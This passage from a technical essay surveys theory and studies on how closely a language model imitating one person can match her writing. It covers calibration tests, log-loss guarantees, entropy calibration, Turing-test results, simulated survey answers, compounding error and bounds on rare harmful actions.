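Calibration that sorts the rounds by exact forecast would require far more rounds. Farina and Perdomo cite a lower bound of $d^{\,\text{poly}(1/\varepsilon)}$ rounds, where $d$ is the number of possible outcomes. If the polynomial were simply $1/\varepsilon$, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and an error of 0.1 would require about $10^{47}$ rounds. For tests with a fixed norm, the number of rounds Defensive Generation needs grows only as $1/\varepsilon^2$.

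### Tests the method leaves out

The guarantee applies to the forecasts that the rule computes from the network's features, not to the network's own next-token probabilities. The class has no tests for patterns in Vera's writing that no linear function of the features can detect. Richer kernels add tests, but a test that requires a long computation, such as checking the factors of a large number, may have an enormous norm or not be in the class. The tests also have access only to the forecasts that the program made, whereas tests at the third and fourth levels can query the program about other messages or read its code.

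When outcomes are numbers instead of tokens, the tests cover even less. If the program forecasts how long Vera takes to reply, Defensive Generation can match the averages of the delay, its square and higher powers up to a chosen limit, both over all invitations and within every group that a small decision tree can pick out. But different distributions can share all of these averages, so the program may still misjudge how often she takes more than a day.

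Farina and Perdomo use daily rainfall in all 50 US states as an example of an outcome made up of many numbers. The tests check the average in each state and the correlations between pairs of states. To satisfy them, the method constructs a distribution over at most 101 possible rainfall patterns across the states. If the tests check only the averages, one pattern is enough, and the forecast contains no uncertainty.

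In the language example, each test also applies to one token at a time, given the text Vera actually wrote before it. Whether a message contradicts itself or gives away a secret by the end depends on the whole message rather than on any single next token. A developer could treat each message as one outcome, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 200-token message has about $10^{940}$ possible outcomes, and the method's running time grows with the number of outcomes.

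## What training on human text guarantees, and how trained imitators test

Developers train a language model to minimize its log loss on a large body of human text, rather than building it by defensive forecasting, and they usually stop changing its weights after training. Cao and Vempala prove that minimizing log loss can be enough to ensure that no small test distinguishes the model's text from human text, even over many tokens. Their assumptions are strong, however, and trained networks still fail some very simple tests.

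### Tests that look several tokens ahead

A next-$k$-token test reads a text up to some position, together with the $k$ tokens that follow, and returns 0 or 1. For example, it could return 1 if a phrase recurs within the next ten tokens. To apply it, one takes a text of $n$ tokens that Vera really wrote, stops at position $i$ and lets the program write the next $k$ tokens. The test's advantage is the average difference between its results on the program's continuation and on Vera's own:

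$$\alpha=\mathbb E\left[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(d_i(\tilde y)-d_i(y)\big)\right].$$

Here $y$ is Vera's text, and $\tilde y$ is the same text up to position $i$, followed by the program's words. If Vera repeats a phrase at 10% of positions and the program at 30%, the advantage is 0.2. As with the gaps in earlier sections, its sign doesn't matter.

Cao and Vempala use worked calculations as an example of training texts. A small test can check whether each step follows from the one before. If no small test can tell the program's output from its training texts, mistakes within $k$ tokens are about as rare in the output as in those texts.

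### How a successful test lowers the loss

We can use a successful test to improve the program. This is the idea behind the regularity lemma, applied here to whole stretches of $k$ tokens. The corrected program multiplies the probability of every continuation the test flags by $e^{-\alpha}$, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. In the example, $e^{-0.2}$ is 0.82, and the share of continuations with a repeated phrase falls from 30% to 26%. The expected log loss on Vera's real text falls by 0.036 nats for every ten-token stretch.

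In general, suppose the test flags the program's continuation with probability $b$ and Vera's with probability $r$. Before rescaling, the probabilities add up to $Z=1-b(1-e^{-\alpha})$. The correction therefore lowers the expected log loss on this stretch by

$$-\ln Z-\alpha r\;\ge\;\alpha(b-r)-\frac{\alpha^2}{2}.$$

Stretches that start at neighboring positions overlap, so the program can't correct all of them at once. Cao and Vempala sort them into $k$ groups by starting position. With $k=10$, one group starts at positions 1, 11, 21 and so on. Stretches in the same group don't overlap, and in at least one group the average of $b-r$ is at least about $\alpha$. Correcting the roughly $n/k$ stretches in that group lowers the divergence of the whole text by about $\alpha^2n/2k$ or more. Cao and Vempala state a somewhat smaller figure that holds for every text length:

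$$\frac{\alpha^2 n}{4k},\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{\alpha^2}{4k}\ \text{per token}.$$

### Why nobody needs to know the test

Suppose a developer finds the network of a given size with the lowest log loss, then does the same for a slightly larger size. If a small test had an advantage above $\varepsilon$ against the smaller network, the corrected version of that network would fit within the larger size. Its loss would be lower by at least $\varepsilon^2/4k$ per token, and the best network of the larger size would do at least as well. So if the loss falls by less than that, the developer knows, without having to search for tests, that no small test has an advantage above $\varepsilon$.

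For tests that read 100 tokens and an advantage of 0.1, the threshold is

$$\frac{0.1^2}{4\times100}=2.5\times10^{-5}\ \text{nats per token}.$$

This threshold applies to the difference between two networks' losses, which a developer can measure. Computing the KL divergence from the log loss requires the entropy of human text, which is unknown, but the entropy cancels out of the difference. If the two networks' losses on a token typically differ by 0.1 nats, the developer needs about 400 million independent tokens to estimate the average difference to within a fifth of the threshold.

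The loss can fall by more than the threshold only a limited number of times. A network that guesses uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8 nats per token, so at most about 430,000 increases in size can each lower the loss by $2.5\times10^{-5}$. Cao and Vempala pick the first size at random from a range with ten times as many steps. The drop in loss between the first two networks is then below the threshold with probability at least 90%, so training two networks is usually enough.

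The guarantee covers every test that a recurrent network with up to $\ell$ nodes can run within a set time $\tau$. The size of the trained network is of order

$$\frac{k^2(\ell+k)}{\varepsilon^4}.$$

With $k=100$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and tests of 1,000 nodes, the size is 110 billion nodes, ignoring constants. It doesn't depend on the length of the text or on how complicated its writer is.

The running time is far worse. To rescale the probabilities, the corrected network has to go through every possible continuation of $k$ tokens, and each further correction multiplies the time again. Even with a vocabulary of two tokens, the bound is of order

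$$\tau\,(k2^k)^{O(k/\varepsilon^2)}.$$

In the example, this is about $10^{321{,}000}$ times the test's own running time if the constant in the exponent is 1. Cao and Vempala note that some kinds of text allow shortcuts that avoid listing every continuation, but they think others, such as numbers followed by their prime factors, do not.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies to networks that minimize the loss over all networks within the size and time limits. Gradient descent, the usual training method, finds good networks but isn't guaranteed to find the best. The argument still works if the smaller network is a little worse than the best of its size, because any improvement on it would show up in the best larger network. But if the larger network falls short of the best of its size by more than the threshold, the comparison can miss an improvement that a test would have made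 possible.

The time limit also matters because a real language model uses a modest, fixed amount of computation per token, while the theorem compares networks that may take astronomically long to run. Even if the loss stops falling among fast networks, small tests may still detect a flaw, because correcting it could take more time than those networks have.

Cao and Vempala prove their result for recurrent networks, which carry a memory of fixed size from one token to the next. Their construction saves a copy of that memory so the network can try out continuations and return to where it was. Most current language models are transformers, which access earlier tokens directly, so the size bound doesn't automatically apply to them.

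The theorem also assumes that the developer can minimize the expected loss over the true distribution, but it does not establish how much text this takes. *On the Sample Complexity of Next-Token Prediction* (Yüksel and Flammarion, 2025) studies this question for Markov chains of a fixed order, in which only the last few tokens affect the next one. It shows that the error on the training sequence shrinks at the best possible rate as the sequence gets longer, but the error on new sequences has an additional term.

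Unlike many other results, Cao and Vempala's bound doesn't assume that the network can represent the writer's distribution. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) describes how errors can grow with the length of the generated text when the network can't represent it. The bound avoids this growth only because every test starts from a real text and reads just the next $k$ tokens. Once the program has written several messages, it is continuing its own text, and the theorem no longer covers what it writes next.

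Finally, like multiaccuracy, the guarantee is weak for small groups. If Vera wrote a millionth of the training text, a test that applies only to her messages has an advantage of at most 0.000001, even if it succeeds perfectly on them. Training on everyone's text therefore guarantees almost nothing about imitating a particular person. A developer who wants that guarantee for Vera has to minimize the loss on her messages, and there are far fewer of them.

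### A trained predictor against an opponent

An opponent can deliberately make the text differ from the training distribution. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (Mohri, Sanford and colleagues, 2026) studies what a next-token predictor can guarantee in that case. The predictor forecasts an opponent's next move, and a player uses the forecast to choose an action. Regret is again the player's shortfall against the best fixed action, here averaged over the rounds. In the simplest game, the player guesses whether the next outcome will be 0 or 1 and earns a point for each correct guess.

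If the predictor has perfectly learned the distribution that the outcomes come from, choosing the best action for each forecast gives an expected regret of zero or less. But this rule is deterministic, so an adversary can cause a large regret. Mohri and colleagues therefore have the player randomize over $T$ rounds, choosing each action with probability proportional to $e^{\sqrt T u}$, where $u$ is the action's expected payoff. With 10,000 rounds and a forecast that gives 1 a 51% chance, the player guesses 1 about 88% of the time.

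With this way of playing, even Laplace's rule guarantees that the regret goes to zero on every sequence, because the player closely follows Hedge, a standard algorithm that favors actions that have done better so far. Many other predictors don't guarantee this. For example, if a predictor always gives a 1 the probability 1/3, the player almost always guesses 0 and is wrong nearly every time against an opponent who plays only 1s.

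Any predictor with access to the whole history can be modified to avoid such losses with almost no change to its distribution. The modified predictor tracks the regret that its original forecasts would have caused, and switches permanently to Laplace's rule if this regret exceeds Hedge's by more than a set margin. With two actions and a million rounds, a margin that has shrunk to about 0.02 per round by the end keeps the total variation distance between the original and modified predictors below $2\times10^{-12}$. The distance is this small because the switch almost never happens on sequences from the original distribution.

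Two predictors can be almost identical in total variation distance even though an opponent can exploit only one of them, so closeness to the training distribution doesn't show how well a predictor will do against an opponent. As Mohri and colleagues point out, the two also can't be distinguished efficiently from samples, so training on ordinary data doesn't favor the safer predictor.

The modification relies on the predictor's memory of earlier mistakes. A network with fixed weights can have this memory, because the opponent's real moves appear in its context. But a limited context can hide the mistakes. Suppose a program's context holds only Vera's last 100 replies. In its training data, the first 100 replies are coin tosses and every later reply repeats the one 100 places before it, so the program learns to copy. Now Vera plays the adversary. After the first 100 replies, she always gives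 the opposite of the reply 100 places back.

The program is wrong in every round from 101 to 200. By the time a mistake could be detected, the older reply that the program copied has just dropped out of view, and the replies still in view look like coin tosses, exactly as they did in training. Over 200 rounds the program is right about 50 times, while a player who always said yes would be right exactly 100 times.

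Mohri and colleagues prove that the problem is general. If the context covers half of the rounds, there is a predictor that nobody can repair without lengthening the context. Every alternative with the same context length either differs from it by more than 1/24 in total variation distance or has regret of more than 1/24 per round against some sequence.

A longer context solves the problem, but the bound on regret per round falls slowly, as $1/\sqrt\Delta$ for $\Delta$ additional tokens, up to logarithmic factors. For a million rounds and 10,000 additional tokens, the theorem can guarantee a regret of at most about 0.16 and a total variation distance of at most 0.0001.

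Large language models don't acquire low regret automatically. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) found simple games in which GPT-4 did not have low regret. Mohri and colleagues show that a transformer needs only four more layers to approximate the modified predictor. To test the method, they trained small transformers on sequences of 1,024 bits, in which each bit was 1 with probability 1/3 in the first half and 2/3 in the second.

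One network was trained only on this data. A second was also trained on sequences from a process like Laplace's rule. In each of these sequences, the first network's regret had become too high, and the second network learned only from what came after that point. On eight different random processes, with 128 sequences each, the second network's regret always went towards zero. On sequences like the original data, both networks had a regret of about −0.16, so they did better than any fixed guess.

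The networks' distributions were much farther apart than the theorem allows for the ideal modification. Over whole sequences, the total variation distance between the modified and original networks was 0.76. Whole-sequence distance is a strict measure, though. Even two networks trained on the same original data, differing only in their random seeds, were 0.42 apart. Per token, the corresponding distances were only 0.020 and 0.016.

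These figures also show that Cao and Vempala's condition on minimizing the loss is demanding, even in this experiment, where the data were only biased coin tosses. If two networks are 0.0156 apart per token, at least one of them is 0.0078 or more from the truth. By Pinsker's inequality, that network's loss is at least 0.00012 nats per token above the best possible, almost five times the threshold of $2.5\times10^{-5}$.

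### Entropy of generated text

Cao and Vempala's tests stop after $k$ tokens, but an imitator may have to write for much longer. Entropy calibration checks whether generated text becomes more erratic than human text. It uses a single test, which scores each token by the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave it. The average score is the network's log loss on human text and its entropy per token on its own text. The network is entropy calibrated if the two are equal.

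Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, found that the language models of the time failed this test badly. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the average rose from 3.17 nats on human text to 4.11 nats on the model's own text. They reported the exponentials of these averages, 23.7 and 61.2, which can be read as the number of plausible next words. The averages for three other models also rose, by 0.2 to 0.5 nats.

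The theory allows such a drift even if the network predicts real text almost perfectly. Braverman and colleagues bound the difference between entropy and log loss for a network with an average divergence of $\varepsilon$ nats per word, after mixing in a tiny share of random text. For texts of 1,000 words, a vocabulary of 50,000 and a divergence of 0.0001 nats per word, the bound still allows a difference of 4.8 nats. They also show that bounds of this form cannot be improved in the worst case.

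Newer and larger networks have the same problem. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) measured networks with 410 million to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families. (Steven Cao is a different person from Xinyuan Cao, Vempala's coauthor.) Each network received 128 tokens of a Wikipedia article, a story or a programming solution and generated up to 1,024 tokens. In each setting, they compared 5,000 generated texts with 5,000 human texts. The entropy on generated text was higher than the log loss on human text, and the difference grew as the text got longer, while the log loss stayed level or fell slightly.

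Larger networks were hardly better calibrated on prose. In the newer families, the calibration error fell roughly as the −0.13 power of the number of parameters on articles and stories, and as the −0.35 power on code. If these trends continued, reducing the error tenfold would require networks about 700 times as large for code and 50 million times as large for prose. In the two older families, size made almost no difference on prose.

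Cao and colleagues suggest that rare words explain the difference. In their simplified model, the network derails whenever it writes a word it saw only once in training, because it hasn't learned how to continue. If the $i$-th most common word has a frequency proportional to $1/i^a$, the probability of writing such a word falls as $m^{1/a-1}$ with $m$ words of training data. In the code data, $a$ is about 1.5, so the probability falls as $m^{-1/3}$. In prose, $a$ is close to 1, so the probability hardly falls. More text keeps bringing new rare words. They consider this link tentative because they have only three datasets.

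Developers usually deal with the drift by making unlikely tokens less likely or ruling them out. In the experiments, a lower sampling temperature, which favors likely tokens, brought the entropy down to the log loss. But it also raised the log loss, because the network gave too little probability to unusual things that people do write. Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a network into an assistant, had the same two effects, and the largest tuned networks had too little entropy. A program that starts from a chat assistant may therefore imitate Vera with too little variety.

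Ruling out tokens to pass this one test makes the program easier to detect with other tests. Suppose a sampling method excludes one in a thousand of the tokens that Vera would write. If these tokens occur independently in her writing, a 1,000-token text by Vera contains at least one of them with probability 63%, and a text by the program never does. A detector with access to the network's probabilities only has to look for an excluded token.

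In principle, a developer can fix the drift without making the log loss worse. Braverman and colleagues' method multiplies the probability of each whole text by an exponential function of its score, much as Cao and Vempala correct stretches of $k$ tokens. Finding the right scale would require a sum over all possible texts. Cao and colleagues avoid that sum by adjusting each token's probability according to how much entropy is likely to follow it. They prove that this works if separate models can predict the future entropy accurately, but they don't consider it practical because it would need one model for every position and every token in the vocabulary.

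### Conversations with human judges

Turing tests use human judges to tell people from programs. In the three-party version, a judge chats with a person and a program at the same time and then decides which is the person. The test class consists of the checks ordinary people can make by asking questions for a few minutes. This class is hard to define mathematically, but it includes tests that adapt to earlier answers, and it applies to whole conversations.

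Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the best-known recent version at UC San Diego. As *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) describes the study, 284 people took part in eight rounds of five minutes each, as judges or as the human witness. Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة تختبر قدرة الذكاء الاصطناعي على تقليد البشر في المحادثة* puts the total at almost 500 people, students and paid online participants, for the published version, which includes a replication with some chats of up to 15 minutes. It reports how often judges picked each program as the human:

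| Program | Instructions | Picked as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | detailed persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | detailed persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | no detailed persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | no detailed persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s | its own fixed rules | 23% |
| GPT-4o | baseline | 21% |

UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* presents the result as the first time that judges in Turing's format identified models as human as often as they did people. For Llama with a persona, the difference from 50% wasn't statistically significant. GPT-4.5 with a persona fooled its judges, but like the model in Wang and colleagues' study, it remained distinguishable because judges picked it as the human too often, 73% of the time. Since each judge compared one program with one person, that rate implies a total variation distance of at least 0.23 between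 the program's side of a conversation and a person's.

Even a result of exactly 50% would show little more than that the judges' mistakes balance out. If GPT-4.5 had received the detailed persona in 38% of its conversations, judges would have picked it as the human half the time overall. But they would have been wrong in 73% of the conversations with the persona and right in 64% of those without it. A test that could detect the persona's style would distinguish the program from a person in both kinds of conversation.

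A detector that learns from labeled transcripts has an advantage over a judge who must rely on prior ideas about how machines write. Against GPT-4.5 with the persona, a detector that also received the judges' verdicts could reach 73% accuracy by learning to reverse them. Against Llama with the persona, the verdicts contain little information, so a detector would have to find other signs in the text. *Inverse Turing Bench* turns 557 pairs of these conversations into a fixed set for automatic judges, which makes such comparisons possible.

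Judges did somewhat better in a larger but simpler study. *Who are you?* (2026) reports that more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a single partner, either a person or one of several language models with a persona. They identified the partner correctly in 68% of all games, but in only 60% of games against a program. A two-minute chat with one partner is a weaker test than a five-minute direct comparison, but the two studies used different programs, so the results don't show how much the format matters.

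*The Collective Turing Test* (2025), in which people tried to tell which of two online discussions among several users was human, found that the length of the discussions had no significant overall effect on success (p = 0.36). Success peaked at length eight and then declined, which suggests that more text doesn't always make the task easier.

Adding sound makes the test much stronger. *Human or Machine?* (2026) had people judge spoken dialogues with a range of speech systems, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In English, listeners judged human speakers to be human in 86.7% of cases, but no system in more than 37.8%. In Chinese, the figures were 70.0% and 36.6%. The listeners' verdict alone therefore separates the best system from people in English by a distance of about 0.49. Newer voices may do better, but passing with typed messages doesn't mean a system will pass in speech.

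### Language models as judges

Language models are cheap to use as judges, but without special training they can be bad at telling people from models. Qubit's *Az AI sem ismeri fel az AI-t a fordított Turing-teszten* (2026) reports an experiment at Université Paris Cité with seven language models from about mid-2025. In each of 238 tests, one of these models asked a hidden partner up to ten questions. The partner was either one of 20 volunteers or another model.

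The interrogators identified the hidden model in 3 of 49 tests when it had only minimal instructions to act human, and never when it had a detailed persona and instructions to answer briefly and make occasional typing errors. They mistook their human partners for machines in 17 of 140 tests.

The interrogators' verdicts nevertheless contained some information about the models with a detailed persona. The interrogators never called one of these models a machine, so in this comparison a verdict of "machine" meant that the partner was a person. Read this way, the verdicts give a gap of 0.12 between people and models. The interrogators drew the wrong conclusion from the right question, which is the kind of mistake that training on labeled examples can correct.

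Developers can easily remove some differences once someone has noticed them. The models with a detailed persona wrote 39 words per answer on average and the volunteers wrote 38, so a detector that relied on average length could not tell them apart. An imitator corrected in this way can pass each known test and still fail a new one.

### Simulated survey answers

Researchers also use language models in place of participants in surveys and experiments, where they want to know how a whole group answers. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) calls the early evidence mixed. Argyle and colleagues found that models given demographic descriptions in their instructions could reproduce overall patterns in US political surveys. Bisbee and colleagues found that such answers can misrepresent how much people vary, in the population and within subgroups.

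These findings don't conflict, because they come from different test classes. Suppose half of a group rates a policy 1 out of 5 and the other half rates it 5. A program that always answers 3 passes a test of the average but fails any test of the spread. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo et al., 2023) found that models' answers depend on the order and labels of the options. Testing for this requires more access, because the tester has to put altered versions of the same question to the program.

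Open questions reveal a lack of variety even more clearly. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared human and machine-written answers to a survey question about how drone operators should handle people's data. The comparison stands for tests that count simple features of an answer or measure how similar the answers in a group are:

| Measure | Human answers | Machine-written answers |
|---|---|---|
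| Themes per answer (median) | 1 | 4 |
| Words per answer (median) | 12 | 31 |
| Similarity in meaning within the group (mean) | 0.347 | 0.535 |
| Overlap in wording within the group (mean) | 0.099 | 0.125 |

All four differences were statistically significant. Even a crude detector that labeled every answer of more than 20 words as machine-written would have some success, catching at least half of the machine's answers and mislabeling at most half of the human ones. A developer could ask for shorter answers, but that alone wouldn't make them more varied.

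The similarity measures compare pairs of answers, but if the answers are independent draws, a detector can also succeed on single answers. Pairs of independent answers can be too similar only if the machine gives some answers more often than people do. A detector can learn which answers these are and look for them, though it may need many examples to learn this.

*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) tested GPT-4o as a simulated participant over repeated interactions, comparing it with 30 people in experiments on how well algorithms learn a person's preferences in writing style. GPT-4o did not simulate the participants accurately because it showed signs of bias and a lack of depth. The paper presents this as a case study of the difficulties, not as evidence for or against simulated participants in general.

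Closed survey questions are the only setting here where researchers can compare whole distributions directly. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reviews such comparisons. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used KL divergence and entropy to compare simulated answers with the American Community Survey, and checked for a bias towards the option labeled "A". Another study compared simulated answers with several waves of the World Values Survey in five countries by measuring how much probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

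This works because a closed question has few possible answers and many people answer it. With five options and 1,000 respondents, the standard error of each option's share is at most about 1.6 percentage points. But a program can match the shares on every question separately and still combine the answers in ways that no person would. With 50 such questions there are about $9\times10^{34}$ possible sets of answers, so researchers can check only selected combinations. For a single person such as Vera, they can't estimate even the shares, because she fills in the questionnaire only once.

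## Acting without the person, and rare harmful actions

An imitator saves Vera work only when it writes a reply for her. But defensive forecasting requires her real reply after every forecast, and she doesn't write one when the program replies in her place.

If the program treated the reply it sent as the outcome, every test would compare the program with itself. When it draws a reply $\tilde y$ from its forecast $p$, the error $\tilde y-p$ averages zero for any $p$. A program that accepts 90% of evening invitations would pass the evening test even if Vera would have declined them all. The running errors would be due only to chance, and the rule would adjust its forecasts to that noise.

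The program's messages also affect what Vera's friends write next and become part of the context for its later replies.

### Compounding error

Suppose the program would get one message in a thousand wrong in conversations Vera wrote herself. Its first mistake, say a joke that offends a friend, may lead to a conversation unlike any in her correspondence. In the worst case, every later message is then wrong too. Over 100 messages, the expected number of wrong ones is 4.9, compared with 0.1 if mistakes didn't affect later messages. Over 1,000 messages, it is 368 instead of 1.

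In general, an error rate of $\varepsilon$ per message over $H$ messages can lead to a number of wrong messages of order $H^2\varepsilon$. Ross and Bagnell proved this quadratic bound in 2010 and showed that it is tight even in an environment with only three states, as Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, recount. (Dylan Foster is a different person from Dean Foster, the coauthor of Vohra and Hart.)

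Foster and colleagues showed that training on log loss can avoid the quadratic growth. Suppose first that the context fully determines Vera's replies. Until the program first departs from her replies, the conversation is the same whether Vera or the program writes it, so the probability that a conversation includes at least one departure doesn't depend on who is writing. If a conversation's total score lies between 0 and $R$, the program's expected score is lower than Vera's by at most $R$ times this probability.

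Log loss suits the problem because minimizing it fits the distribution over whole conversations. With $n$ training conversations and a list $\Pi$ of candidate policies that includes Vera's, the shortfall in expected score is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

$$\frac{8R}{n}\,\ln\frac{2|\Pi|}{\delta}.$$

For a million candidates, 10,000 conversations and $\delta=0.01$, this is 1.5% of $R$, whether the conversations have 10 messages or 1,000. This holds only if the list of candidates doesn't grow with the length of the conversations, which is plausible if a network uses the same weights at every position. In experiments, imitators of a simulated walker and of an Atari player did about equally well at all lengths. Imitators that had to close brackets in the right order did worse on longer sequences. Foster and colleagues attribute this to longer sequences requiring a more complex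 network.

Because Vera's replies are partly random, the guarantee is weaker, and the shortfall shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ instead of $1/n$. Suppose her opening message decides whether a friend enjoys the next 100 messages, each worth one point, and she picks the good opening with probability 0.50 or 0.51. An imitator that confuses these probabilities loses one point per conversation on average, but telling them apart takes on the order of $100^2$, or 10,000, conversations. Foster and colleagues prove that this quadratic requirement can be unavoidable, even for a learner that can question the person.

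These results also assume that one of the candidates is exactly Vera's policy. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* shows that the dependence on length can return if none is. Suppose the best network in the class has a squared Hellinger distance of 0.0001 from Vera over a whole text. The total variation distance is then at most the square root of that, 0.01. Training on log loss may still select a network whose squared distance is larger by a factor of order $H$. For 1,000 tokens, ignoring constants, the bound on total variation distance rises to 0.32.

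Any objective that sums a separate loss for each token has this problem, including those used by learners that can query the person. Another estimator avoids it in principle but is impractical to compute. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can keep the factor from growing with sequence length for simple language models with fixed features.

### What questions to the person restore

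In DAgger (Ross et al., 2011), the program writes the messages during training and Vera says at each point what she would have written, so the training data include the situations that the program's own mistakes create. This helps most when mistakes are easy to repair. If no single mistake loses more than $\mu$ points when Vera takes over afterward, the bound on the shortfall is of order $\mu H\ln|\Pi|/n$. When each message is worth up to one point, this bound is smaller than the log-loss bound for a network with shared weights only if $\mu$ is well below 1.

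Asking the person questions can still make learning much easier. In one of Foster and colleagues' examples, the person's first move is too complicated to learn from a modest number of demonstrations, but the best response to a bad first move is simple. The program can make a bad first move and ask her how to recover. This takes only a handful of episodes, while learning only from her past behavior takes a number that grows with the complexity of her first move.

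Questions also restore the test-relative guarantee, at a price. Suppose the program tosses a private coin after receiving each message and asks Vera for her reply with probability $q$. It updates its running errors only in those rounds and divides each update by $q$, so that the updates are right on average. The proof for defensive forecasting still works, but the squared length of the estimated errors now grows by up to $B^2/q$ per round on average. The difference between the estimated and true running errors grows at a similar rate. Together they give

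$$\mathbb E\,\|R_T\|\;\le\;2B\sqrt{\frac Tq}.$$

With $B=1$ and a million messages, asking the person 1% of the time guarantees an average error of at most 0.02 for a test with a coefficient of 1. Seeing every reply would lower that bound to 0.001. The 0.02 bound holds against an adversary that can't predict the coin.

Each test compares what the program writes with what Vera would write at the same point in the same conversation, even if the program has already derailed that conversation. So the program could pass every test and still end up in conversations that Vera would never have got into.

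### Forecasts that change the answer

Vera could instead review a draft of every message. The program would then get constant feedback, but the draft might influence what she sends. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) studies forecasts that change the outcomes they predict. Online guarantees still apply in this case because they hold on every sequence.

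Perdomo also shows how to stop learning without losing the guarantee. The developer runs an online rule for $n$ rounds, keeps all $n$ versions of the forecaster, and picks one at random for each later case. With a million rounds and 1,000 tests that are continuous in the forecast, the gap is at most 0.045 with 99% probability. But the contexts must keep coming from a fixed distribution, so the forecasts may influence only the replies. An imitator that acts alone violates this condition because its messages change the contexts.

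Passing the tests also doesn't determine which behavior the forecasts cause. In Perdomo's example, applied to Vera, she sees the forecast $p$ and accepts with probability $p+0.01$ if $p$ is at most 0.5, and $p-0.01$ otherwise. No single forecast is exactly right, but a forecaster that switches at random between 0.5 and a number just above it can make the gap on any continuous test as small as desired.

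Vera then accepts about half of her invitations, and the forecaster's Brier score is 0.25, the worst possible for a fixed forecast here. If the forecaster always forecast 0, she would accept 1% of invitations, and if it always forecast 1, she would accept 99%. Either way, the score would be 0.01.

Both of these extreme forecasts are off by only 0.01. A developer who tolerates a gap that large would accept a program that keeps Vera at home, one that sends her out almost every time, and one that leaves her undecided. Adding a reward for accuracy would favor the two that make her predictable. Comparing the program with other programs on the replies it received wouldn't reveal the problem, because their forecasts would have led to different replies.

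### A thousand extra harmful actions

Even with full feedback, a small average error can allow a large relative increase in rare harmful actions. Suppose Vera does something harmful, such as giving away a friend's secret, once in a million messages. A test returns 1 if a message is harmful and 0 otherwise. The $\sqrt T$ bound allows a summed error of 1,000 over a million messages, so the expected number of harmful actions could be 1,001 for the program and one for Vera. The average gap would be only 0.001, but the program would do harm about a thousand times as often as Vera.

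Running the program for longer doesn't solve this. The bound falls to one in a million only after $10^{12}$ messages, and by then it allows a million extra harmful actions in total.

The $\sqrt T$ bound is unnecessarily loose for rare events, however. Its proof replaces every squared forecast error with 1, although the errors are tiny if harm is rare and the forecaster considers it unlikely. Perdomo states the bound without this simplification:

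$$\Big|\sum_t f(x_t,p_t)(y_t-p_t)\Big|\;\le\;\|f\|\sqrt{\sum_t\|\Phi(x_t,p_t)\|^2\,(y_t-p_t)^2}.$$

Farina and Perdomo give a bound of the same form for forecasts over many possible actions.

Suppose the harm test is the only test. Let $N$ be the number of harmful actions Vera commits and $e$ the number of extra ones expected from the program. The squared errors add up to at most the sum of the outcomes and the forecasts, which is $N+(N+e)$. Therefore $e^2\le e+2N$, and

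$$e\;\le\;\frac12+\sqrt{\frac14+2N}.$$

For $N=1$, the program takes at most two extra harmful actions in expectation, instead of 1,000. This bound doesn't depend on $T$ and holds even if an adversary decides when Vera does harm.

Adding other tests weakens the bound. If 1,000 yes-or-no tests apply in every round, the same calculation allows 1,002 extra harmful actions. The bound also doesn't restrict when harmful actions happen. With the harm test alone, defensive forecasting copies Vera's last answer, so the program would be certain to commit a harmful action right after her only one.

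### Weighting tests by stakes

Developers often know in which situations harm is likely. Suppose a friend asks for someone else's secret in 100 of the million messages. The developer uses one feature that is always 1 and a second that marks these requests. The second feature has a weight of $w$ when a friend asks for a secret and is 0 otherwise. If $M$ is the number of such requests, the summed error in the harm forecasts is at most

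$$\sqrt{M+\frac{T}{w^2}}\ \text{ on the requests}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt{w^2M+T}\ \text{ over all messages}.$$

| Weight $w$ | Bound on the 100 requests | Bound over all messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,005 |
| 100 | 14 | 1,414 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,050 |

A weight of 100 makes the bound on the requests about 70 times smaller and the overall bound only 41% larger. This works because the situation is rare. Giving every message a weight of 100 would not help, because it would multiply the tests and their errors by the same factor.

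Whatever the weight, the bound on the total error over the $M$ requests is at least $\sqrt M$. With 100 requests, this allows an average error of 0.1 per request. If a friend asks only once, the bound is at least 1, so it does not rule out the program giving away the secret with probability 1.

Running a separate forecaster for each situation gives the $\sqrt M$ bound directly. *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) formulates the general aim that forecasts should be unbiased both overall and over the rounds in which each chosen event occurs. Separate forecasters need a lot of data because each starts with none. Ten overlapping yes-or-no properties give 1,024 combinations. If a million messages are spread evenly over them, each forecaster receives about 977 messages and guarantees an average error of 0.03.

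Both guarantees hold even if an adversary chooses when and how often the friend asks. But the developer must have listed the situation beforehand, the program must recognize it before replying, and Vera must supply her real replies. If she supplies them for a random 1% of messages, the program will get her reply to only one of the 100 requests on average. It would do better with her replies to all 100, but then it would save her no work on these requests.

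A developer can also give rare situations more weight when training a network that will not learn afterward. If the network's average error within a rare situation is small, an adversary can't increase that average just by making the situation more frequent. But the adversary can still search for the request in that situation that the network handles worst and send it repeatedly.

### Handing over decisions before harm occurs

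The program can also use the harm test as a filter, running it on each draft and passing any flagged draft to Vera. This works regardless of when the dangerous situation arises. Vera has to spend time on the flagged drafts, including false alarms. The filter can't stop harm that the test doesn't detect in advance.

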